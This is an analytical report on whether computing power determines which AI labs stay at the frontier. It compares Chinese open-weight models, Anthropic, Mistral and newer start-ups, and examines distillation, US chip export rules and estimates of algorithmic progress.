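Most estimates of the capability lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. They are still a fair guide to China's lag, because Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, but they leave out Alibaba's closed Max models.

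In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of three months on its index, with an average gap of 7 points. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) estimates a lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points for the period since January 2026. The change is too small to show a trend.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reaches a similar figure, 4.4 months, from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in less than a year.

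Dborin (2026) made a similar forecast from a different index, though he didn't believe it. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index that reached zero on the date in its title. When Dborin repeated the exercise for 18 benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months.

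On 3 December, the best open-weight model was three months behind closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

| Model | Lag when its weights came out |
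|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show each lab's lag at its smallest, because a model falls another day behind every day until a better one replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. Its predecessor, K3, was more than six months behind by the time K3.1 Pro appeared. Lags recorded only at release will therefore look smaller than an average over time, such as Epoch AI's.

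The choice of test affects the measured lag even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones, whose questions developers can't see. CAISI, whose tests included private benchmarks, put DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight months behind.

Results on private tests fit the prediction from compute fairly well. At the frontier's rate of growth, a lag of eight months corresponds to 5.5 times less effective compute, close to the sevenfold gap in chips. A lag of four months corresponds to only 2.4 times less, which would mean Chinese labs had made up a factor of three through better methods, copying or tuning for benchmarks. The calculation is crude, since a gap between countries may differ from the gap between their best labs, but it shows that the case against the compute claim depends mostly on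 public tests, where Chinese labs do best.

### Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot's models have improved quickly. The scores and compute estimates in the next table are from Epoch AI. Kimi K3's score comes from a later version of Epoch's index than the other scores. The last column shows the time since a closed model first scored at least as high.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | Earlier closed model | Lag |
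|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.6 | o3 | 6.7 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Unknown | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Unknown | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months |

Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. Moonshot then kept narrowing its lag while the leading American labs were rapidly adding chips. This is some of the best evidence that a lab can stay near the frontier with much less compute.

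Evidence from lags is weaker than it looks, because a tiny difference in score can change a lag by months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.16 in April 2026, just above GPT-5's 150.00. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, which gives Qwen a lag of five months. If Qwen had scored 0.2 points less, its lag would have been more than eight months. The uncertainty in these scores is many times larger than 0.2 points. Kimi K2.6's range, for example, extends from below GPT-5's score to about GPT-5.5 Pro's.

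Moonshot's compute may also have grown quickly. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any model that Chinese labs had advertised training on domestic chips by September, so Moonshot probably trained it on American chips, in China or in a rented data centre abroad. Without a compute estimate for K3, it is unclear whether better methods or more chips did more to reduce the lag.

Alibaba is far richer than Moonshot but hasn't pulled ahead of it. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max used more than three times as much training compute as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower, although the version Epoch AI tested wasn't a dedicated reasoning model. In the summer of 2026, the two companies' best models were less than a point apart. As with Amazon and Microsoft, outsiders don't know how much of Alibaba's compute its model team could use.

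### Distillation

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, may explain part of how Chinese labs keep up, because it can save a great deal of compute. If a lab's model solves a hard programming task once in 64 attempts, the lab needs enough chips to generate 64 attempts, on average, for each success it trains on. If a stronger model can solve the task on the first try, the lab can buy that one answer instead. The lab also benefits from the experiments that made the other model strong, without running them itself. It still has to pretrain a model good enough to learn from the answers.

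Anthropic argued in May 2026 that the United States should tighten chip controls and disrupt Chinese labs' efforts to distil the best American models. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it would benefit from both measures. OpenAI has also tried to stop distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the two companies' efforts have slowed Chinese developers.

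The clearest example is Z.ai, which planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. It missed that date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed person familiar with the matter. That month it instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model a quarter of GLM-5.5's planned size. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models of 2–3 trillion parameters.

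If distillation contributed little, blocking it shouldn't delay a flagship model. But the claim that it did comes from one anonymous source, and a model four times as large could be late for many other reasons. There is no good public measurement of how much capability distillation transfers. Copying answers to familiar kinds of question could explain the weaker results on private tests, but so could benchmark tuning.

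Kimi K3's release date limits how much Moonshot could have distilled from Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and a US export-control order then suspended access to it until 1 July. Moonshot released K3 15 days after access resumed. It had about five weeks at most to collect Fable 5's answers and train on them, and it couldn't use the model for part of that time. That might be enough for some post-training but not for pretraining. Moonshot could still have distilled older models.

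A lab that depends on distillation will usually trail the frontier, because another lab must first build a model worth copying, and collecting that model's answers and training on them takes time. The trailing lab could overtake in some areas by combining answers from several models or adding its own reinforcement learning. But to lead in general ability, it would have to solve problems that no existing model can solve, and it would need its own compute to find the solutions. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

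Compute therefore still matters despite distillation, which lets a follower use the results of the leader's compute for as long as the leader sells access to its best models and can't tell which customers are copying them.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

US controls originally dealt with where chips went and who bought them. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. The Commerce Department confirmed in May 2026 that the rule still applied, according to Quartz (2026).

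A Chinese lab could still use Nvidia chips over the internet without owning or importing them if, for example, a data-centre company in Malaysia bought the chips and gave the lab access. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres by requiring licences. Data-centre companies in Asia soon began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Lost Chinese demand may have contributed, but a 7% fall could have other causes.

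Moonshot's major releases usually come about six months apart. People familiar with the matter told reporters that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is already late and could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Slower releases would increase Moonshot's average lag even if each new model came as close to the leaders as before. Suppose each model is two months behind when it comes out. With six months between releases, the lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to 14 months and averages eight.

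These forecasts support the compute claim, but they come from unnamed people, and Chinese labs have reasons to exaggerate. A company that expects delays may prefer to blame American rules and may also hope to persuade Washington to relax them. Moonshot's estimate is also for a complete loss of access, but the rule allows licences.

Chip controls could hurt Chinese labs even if their models stay close to the frontier. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many AI workers, including ones that do AI research. A lab short of chips may therefore build a model as good as a rival's but be unable to use it as widely.

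### What the next year could show

The new rule may suddenly remove a large share of Chinese labs' compute, which would make the effect of compute easier to measure. If half of that compute comes from chips rented abroad, losing them would double the compute gap. By the same calculation as before, that should add about three months to the lag (ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 0.27 years).

The claim that compute access determines which labs stay at the frontier would gain support if the average lag on Epoch AI's index rose from about four months to seven or more by the end of 2027, and the lag on private tests also grew. The support would be stronger if the labs that had relied most on foreign data centres slowed the most, so that Moonshot lost more ground than a lab with enough chips of its own in China.

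The claim would be doubtful if Moonshot or Alibaba lost its overseas chips, found no comparable replacement and still stayed within four months of the leaders through 2027, on both private and public tests. If either company took first place under those conditions, that would nearly refute the claim.

Results from early 2027 will be weak evidence, because labs may still be releasing models they trained before the rule. The US government could also grant many licences or approve large sales of H200s. In that case, a steady lag would show only that the controls had failed to reduce compute.

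The safeguards against distillation are harder to control for because they tightened at about the same time as the rule. If Chinese labs with plenty of chips also slow down, losing access to American models' outputs is a more likely cause than the rule.

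## Anthropic, Mistral and start-ups founded by leading researchers

Moonshot and Alibaba are short of chips partly because of US export controls, but a new lab in any country is short of chips until investors pay for them. At first it has little to show those investors except its researchers. Anthropic, Mistral AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI all started this way, with senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Of the five, only Anthropic has led the field or come close to OpenAI in compute.

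### Anthropic's compute and its rank

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Two of them, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws, so the company knew unusually well how much a larger training run would improve a model. But it had few chips. At the 2023 rental price of about $3 an hour, according to Epoch AI, the $433 million Anthropic spent on compute that year would have rented about 16,000 H100s for the full year. Even if its year-end fleet was twice that average, it was only about a third of OpenAI's, which was equivalent to 103,000 H100s.

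Epoch AI's estimates for the next two years show Anthropic catching up:

| End of year | Anthropic (H100-equivalents) | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic's compute as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 209,000 | 386,000 | 420,000 | 54% |
| 2025 | 1,190,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,583,000 | 68% |

The 2025 figure for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and OpenAI's at 1.9. OpenAI had a motive to understate Anthropic's capacity, but its number can be partly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by then. Anthropic was also renting many more chips elsewhere.

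Spending suggests a wider gap. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was $6.8 billion, 42% of OpenAI's. But spending may overstate the gap, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year and it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

A 1.5-fold gap is small in an industry that grows this fast. At OpenAI's 2025 growth rate, the gap put Anthropic about three months behind OpenAI at the end of that year, compared with five to six months at the end of 2024.

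Anthropic's models rose in the rankings over the same period, but their rise did not closely follow the growth in its compute. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests that Anthropic reported, though GPT-4 was a year old by then. Later that year, Claude became the stronger model for coding, when Anthropic had about half as much compute as either OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Anthropic finished 2025 third both on Epoch AI's index and in compute. It took first place on the index in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, and *Behold Mythos!* reports that the new Claude models also topped Artificial Analysis's index.

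That lead was less secure than the rankings implied. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a difficult third quarter for Anthropic, when people disliked several Claude Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By November, Anthropic was first again on Artificial Analysis's index with Claude Fable 5.2.

Fable 5.2 had a large lead on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for the model and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Anthropic chose which results to publish, and this comparison uses GPT-6 Astra instead of the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. On Humanity's Last Exam, with tools, Fable 5.2's lead over the next-best model in Anthropic's table was much smaller,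 74.2% to 67.7%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also scored about 21% on the freelance projects, so the company's general methods can't explain all of Fable 5.2's lead. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as the Opus model before it, which suggests that Fable models are larger. If so, some of the lead may have come from extra compute per model.

### Less compute in total, but perhaps not for research

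Anthropic had less compute than OpenAI when it took first place, but it seems to have used a larger share of it for research. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). OpenAI split its compute about evenly between the two in 2025.

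If Anthropic was using two-thirds of its chips for research at the end of 2025, that would be about 790,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 870,000 at OpenAI. Epoch AI finds weak evidence of around a million at Google DeepMind. All three labs would have entered 2026 with similar amounts of research compute, with differences smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. The calculation is rough because it applies a 2026 spending split to a 2025 chip count.

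OpenAI may have pulled ahead in compute again while Anthropic was finishing Fable 5. It planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If that spending grows steadily, tripling each year, OpenAI spent about $18 billion in the first half, twice what Anthropic spent. Anthropic's chips are cheaper, so the gap in computing power would be smaller than the gap in spending.

Anthropic's deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1 came too late to explain the June result. Anthropic announced the deal on 6 May and launched Fable 5 on 9 June. A few partner companies already had access to a related model, Claude Mythos, in April.

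Anthropic seems to have taken the overall lead with less compute than OpenAI, but only after building up a very large amount. Its compute grew nearly sixfold during 2025. Its success in coding in 2024 is better evidence that a lab can succeed with less compute than its competitors, because its two main rivals then had about twice as much. But a twofold disadvantage is far smaller than the tenfold one that would refute the claim that compute is necessary.

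### Usage limits

Anthropic's compute shortage affected its customers more than its researchers. Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. "That is the reason we have had difficulties with compute," he told developers in May (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had been limiting how much developers could use Claude and moving them to usage-based pricing, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

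Colossus 1 gave Anthropic more than 300 megawatts of new capacity. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. When it announced the new capacity, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its coding tool, for paying subscribers and stopped lowering the limits at peak hours for some of them.

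In October Anthropic was again struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). A November survey by the research firm Futurum, cited by Patience, found that limits had slowed or blocked work in the previous 30 days at 62% of companies using Claude, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. The survey counted people who used up their plan's allowance, so it doesn't measure a shortage of chips alone.

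The limits were partly a choice. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, and it spent less than $3 billion on compute to serve customers, so each dollar of that compute brought in more than five dollars of revenue. Anthropic could probably have earned much more by moving chips from research to customers, but it gave up at least some of that money to keep improving its models.

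### Did Anthropic buy too little?

OpenAI told its investors in April 2026 that Anthropic had made a strategic mistake. The memo's subject line was "Compute is the ballgame", according to taekim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI predicted that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027, and described it as "operating on a meaningfully smaller curve". OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030. Amodei had said in February that Anthropic was spending somewhat less than its competitors.

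OpenAI also pointed investors to an analysis by Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery. He had suggested that Anthropic might have limited Mythos to a few partners because it lacked the capacity for a general release (Quartz, 2026). It is also plausible that Anthropic was concerned about misuse, since it added safeguards to Fable 5, the version it later released to the public. When reporters asked about the memo, Anthropic referred them to remarks by its finance chief, Krishna Rao, about a new deal with Google and the chipmaker Broadcom for about 3.5 gigawatts from 2027.

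Two months after the memo, Anthropic had the top-ranked model. OpenAI was right about the cost, though. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than under its long-term ones. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates that compute took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the second. Anthropic named the short-term compute as a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million.

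Buying too little compute had therefore cost Anthropic money and inconvenienced its customers, but there is no clear sign that it lowered the company's rank. The causes Mowshowitz gives for the rough patch in the third quarter have more to do with the models and the terms for using them than with a lack of compute. Caution also made sense when Anthropic placed its orders, because compute contracts can last many years, and a company that bought enough for 80-fold growth but grew only tenfold could have gone bankrupt.

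By October Anthropic was no longer holding back on compute. Its investor prospectus said that its frontier models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies routinely list even unlikely risks in such documents, so the statement alone is weak evidence, but Anthropic has also committed about $895 billion to future compute and infrastructure. About a quarter of that is conditional, for example on a supplier finding finance, or can be cancelled.

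Parekh (2026) in *AI* puts Anthropic's expected capacity at 5 gigawatts in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028, based on reporting by The Information. These figures are well above OpenAI's forecast in April.

Anthropic also depends on its competitors for much of this capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply its compute, own stakes in the company, buy its models and sell their own. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that they could put their own needs first. Its staff have reduced this risk by spending years writing software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. Engineering skill gave Anthropic access to more compute, because it could rent chips that a lab tied to Nvidia's software would find hard to use.

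### Mistral

Arthur Mensch, formerly of DeepMind, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta. Its first model, Mistral 7B, came out that September. It had 7.3 billion parameters and beat Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was almost twice its size, on every test Mistral reported. Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model, followed in December. It used about 13 billion of its 47 billion parameters for each token, yet it matched or beat Llama 2 70B on most tests.

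Mistral's small models took little compute to run for their quality, but they may have taken a lot to train. Meta trained Llama 2 13B on 2 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, Mistral 7B would have needed the same training compute if Mistral had used about 3.6 trillion tokens. Mistral didn't publish its token count, so longer training may partly explain the models' quality.

Mistral came closest to the frontier in February 2024, when it described its new Mistral Large as the second-best model available to developers, after GPT-4. Mistral Large 2 followed in July. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly as much as training GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 16 months earlier.

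Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which are about as fast at calculation as H100s. A three-month run at 40% utilisation would use 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The length is a guess, but if it is right, Mistral used less than half as much training compute as for Large 2, a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

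At launch, Mistral reported that Large 3 ranked second on LMArena among non-reasoning open-weight models and sixth among all open-weight models. Closed models ranked higher still. In late October 2026, Mistral remained outside the top six on Artificial Analysis's index.

A lack of compute only partly explains Mistral's fall. DeepSeek's V3.2 came out in the same month as Large 3 and scored within a few points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, even though its training run was probably less than half the size of Large 3's. V3.2 could reason before answering, while Large 3 launched without a reasoning version. Mistral seems to have been late with the methods that mattered most in 2025, but it may also have lacked the compute to develop them.

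xAI is a useful comparison, because it started a month before Mistral and also hired experienced researchers. By the end of 2024 it had raised more than $12 billion, against a little over €1 billion for Mistral. Two months later it joined the leading group, while Mistral was falling back. The two companies differed in other ways, including how much they cared about leading. Mistral sells to European companies and governments that want models they can run themselves, and such customers don't always need the strongest one.

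Mistral has since raised more money, including €1.7 billion in September 2025. It also announced a data centre near Paris with 18,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its first phase. By Epoch AI's conversion for that generation, they equal about 46,000 H100s, less than 3% of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Labs without a model to rank

Three younger start-ups raised billions of dollars before they had a general-purpose model of their own to show.

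| Lab | Founders | Raised by the end of 2025 | Released by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy (2024) | About $3 billion | Nothing |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, with several former colleagues (2025) | About $2 billion | Tinker, a service for adapting other developers' open-weight models |
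| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, formerly of DeepMind (2024) | Over $2 billion | Asimov, a coding agent |

These start-ups' early records can't show whether talent makes up for a shortage of compute. Safe Superintelligence said at its founding that it would release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so it may have made important discoveries or none. Tinker's quality depends largely on the models that customers adapt with it. Asimov showed that Reflection could build a product, but not that it could train a frontier model.

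Sutskever has argued that his lab is less short of compute than it looks. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that the large labs use much of their compute to serve customers, and that showing a new idea works doesn't require the largest possible run. The first point is fair, but the gap in research compute is still large. If Safe Superintelligence spent its whole $3 billion on chips over two years, at the $1.95 an hour that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024, it could rent about 88,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of what OpenAI was using for research at the end of 2025.

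Sutskever's second point is harder to test. The researchers who invented the Transformer trained it on only eight chips, so a small lab can discover something important. To stay at the frontier with such a discovery, the lab would have to keep it secret or scale it up before a larger lab did.

These companies can also lose the people who attracted the money. In 2025, Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, also joined Meta. Two other Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Anthropic still had all seven of its founders then. It is hard to say how much this helped Anthropic, since researchers are more likely to stay at a lab that is doing well.

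Thinking Machines may soon provide a better test. It has an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least 1 gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips, starting in early 2027. That would be more than half of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, and the chips would be newer. However, FutureSearch slightly lowered its forecast of Thinking Machines' compute because a site this size requires enormous capital.

Even famous founders may have to wait for chips. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had all done influential research at Google, launched Discovery Loop in August 2026. FutureSearch's median forecast is that the company will have 0.21 gigawatts of compute in 2028. OpenAI had about that much in 2023, and Anthropic expects to have more than 70 times as much in 2028.

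### Whether compute or success came first

Anthropic secured its first large supply of compute before it built its best models. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion. Claude still trailed GPT-4 at the time, and the investors were backing the founders' reputation and promising early models. Anthropic had the talent first, and that talent attracted the funding for compute.

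After that, Anthropic gained most of its compute through commercial success. Demand for coding and agentic work raised its annualised revenue from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its largest chip deals followed. Epoch AI finds that institutional investors now lend against Anthropic's promise of long-term payments, as long as suppliers such as Broadcom and Google carry part of the risk. A lab without revenue can't easily borrow this way.

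The newer start-ups' founders were just as distinguished, but entry cost much more by the time they started. Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on compute in 2024, about as much as each of the three had raised by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent that much every three or four weeks.

Anthropic rose from 2023 to 2025 despite having less compute than its rivals. Its staff made better use of what they had, particularly for coding, which customers turned out to be willing to pay for. But compute seems necessary for staying at the top. OpenAI and Google were each roughly quadrupling their compute in 2025, and Anthropic would have needed ever larger gains in efficiency to keep up on the chips it had in 2024. Instead, it used the income from its models to expand its compute faster than either. Mistral also made efficient models early on, but neither its income nor its investors paid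 for a comparable expansion.

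## Whether algorithms, data or talent can replace compute: the cases compared

Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot have ranked higher than their supply of chips would suggest, while Google and Meta have at times ranked lower. The next table compares the main cases. The compute column shows each lab's capacity at the end of 2025 as a share of OpenAI's, unless otherwise noted. Each lab's best position comes from the ranking that favoured it most. The last column shows whether the case weakens the claim that a lab needs roughly as much compute as its rivals (necessity) or the claim that enough compute keeps a lab at the frontier (sufficiency).

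| Lab | Compute relative to OpenAI's | Advantage other than total compute | Best position | Position in November 2026 | Claim weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | First reasoning models | First | Second | Neither |
| Google DeepMind | 91% | Cheap in-house chips | First | Third | Sufficiency |
| Anthropic | 68% | Strong coding models | First | First | Necessity, slightly |
| Meta | 57% | Money to hire rivals' researchers | Second, before a revision of the index | Below the top three | Sufficiency |
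| SpaceXAI | 35% | Fast construction, Cursor's coding data | Joint second | Below the top three | Neither clearly |
| DeepSeek | About 13% or less (2024) | Efficient methods | Close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning | Below the top three | Necessity, slightly |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Efficient training, perhaps distillation | Third | Below the top three, first among open-weight developers | Necessity, if its compute is as low as it seems |
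| Microsoft and Amazon | Unknown | Millions of chips of their own | Never in the top group | Below the top three | Sufficiency, slightly |
| Mistral | Under 3% (planned site) | Efficient small models | Second in early 2024, by its own account | Outside the top six | Neither |

There is fairly good evidence that compute alone does not keep a lab at the frontier. Google and Meta both had large amounts of compute and still spent months behind labs with similar amounts. The evidence that a lab can stay at the frontier without comparable compute is weaker. Anthropic was short of compute by a factor of two at most after 2024, DeepSeek usually trailed by about eight months, and estimates of Moonshot's compute are guesses. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, no lab known to have less than half of OpenAI's compute has held first place on Epoch AI's index.

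The labs at the top keep changing places. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 in September 2026 (Epoch AI, *AI software progress*), and Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). Small differences in method or timing can evidently decide which lab is first among those with similar compute. A lab would need a much larger advantage in algorithms, data or talent to overcome a tenfold shortage of compute.

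### How fast methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, or about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

This estimate covers only pretraining, and several later ones are higher. The main analysis in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, finds a sixfold gain a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including post-training, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets its much higher figure by tracking only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute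 so far.

All of these numbers are uncertain. Developers rarely disclose training compute, so trend lines are often based on a handful of models, and one unusual pair can distort them. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used about a fifth of the compute. Compounded over a year, that monthly gain would be 244-million-fold (5^12). The statistical models also typically assume that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated rate much lower.

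*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that older estimates of three- or fourfold algorithmic progress a year measure different things, even though they seem to confirm one another. One tracks the falling cost of running models rather than training them, and the post attributes most of that fall to distillation.

### What a compute gap costs in time

Suppose two labs both increase their compute fourfold a year and both adopt new methods as soon as they appear, which makes each operation 2.8 times as effective every year. Their effective compute grows 4 × 2.8 = 11.2-fold a year. If one lab has a tenth of the other's compute, it reaches the leader's current level after

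ln 10 / ln 11.2 ≈ 0.95 years,

or about 11 months. The leader has moved on by then, so the lag never closes. Faster progress in methods shortens the lag but leaves the gap in effective compute at tenfold.

| Estimate of efficiency gains | Gain per year | Lag with a tenth of the compute | Lag with a seventh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8× | 11 months | 10 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 9 months | 7 months |
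| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 7 months | 6 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* | 60× | 5 months | 4 months |

Compute may be growing a little more slowly than this. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the combined capacity of all AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the first lag in the table would be about a month longer.

The predictions in the last column roughly fit the gap between the United States and China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a sevenfold difference. Chinese and other open-weight models trail by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The predictions also range from four to ten months, so we can't tell from the lags whether Chinese labs do better than their compute predicts.

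*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on AI research, uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the index each time its effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.72). At that rate, a tenfold increase adds 6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points, and a sevenfold increase adds about 12.6.

The actual gap between open and closed models in 2026 averaged about 8 points, which corresponds to a 3.4-fold difference in effective compute. If the open models' developers had a seventh of the leaders' compute, they made up about a factor of two through better methods, distillation or tuning for benchmarks. On the same assumption, the developer of Kimi K3, which was 5 points behind Claude Fable 5, made up a factor of three. Both gains are much smaller than what would be needed to offset a tenfold shortage of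 compute.

The slope of 6.5 also allows a rough check on the efficiency estimates. The frontier rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, which implies that effective compute grew about 8.6-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, methods improved only about twofold. If training compute hardly grew, as Epoch AI suggests happened in a recent year, methods improved more than eightfold. The higher estimates are therefore plausible only for periods when the largest training runs stopped growing.

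### Why better methods also help the leader

A more efficient training method lowers the cost of existing capabilities and raises the performance that a given budget can buy. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, partly because hardware got cheaper. Thousands of people could then afford to do it, but anyone with $1,000 to spend could train something far better. Followers therefore get old capabilities cheaply, while leaders who adopt the same methods still reach new ones first.

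Pilz and colleagues identify an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. On these tasks, the leader's extra compute eventually improves results very little, and others catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody needs a large data centre to compete at that task. Something similar may be happening with routine coding and customer service, where Microsoft and DeepSeek sell models that are cheap and good enough. General capability shows no such ceiling yet.

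The argument also assumes that all labs get new methods at the same time. A leader can widen its lead by keeping its discoveries secret, or lose much of it by publishing its weights.

Some methods benefit the leading lab more even when every lab has them. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. They took a small modern Transformer, removed its newer components one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of these components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

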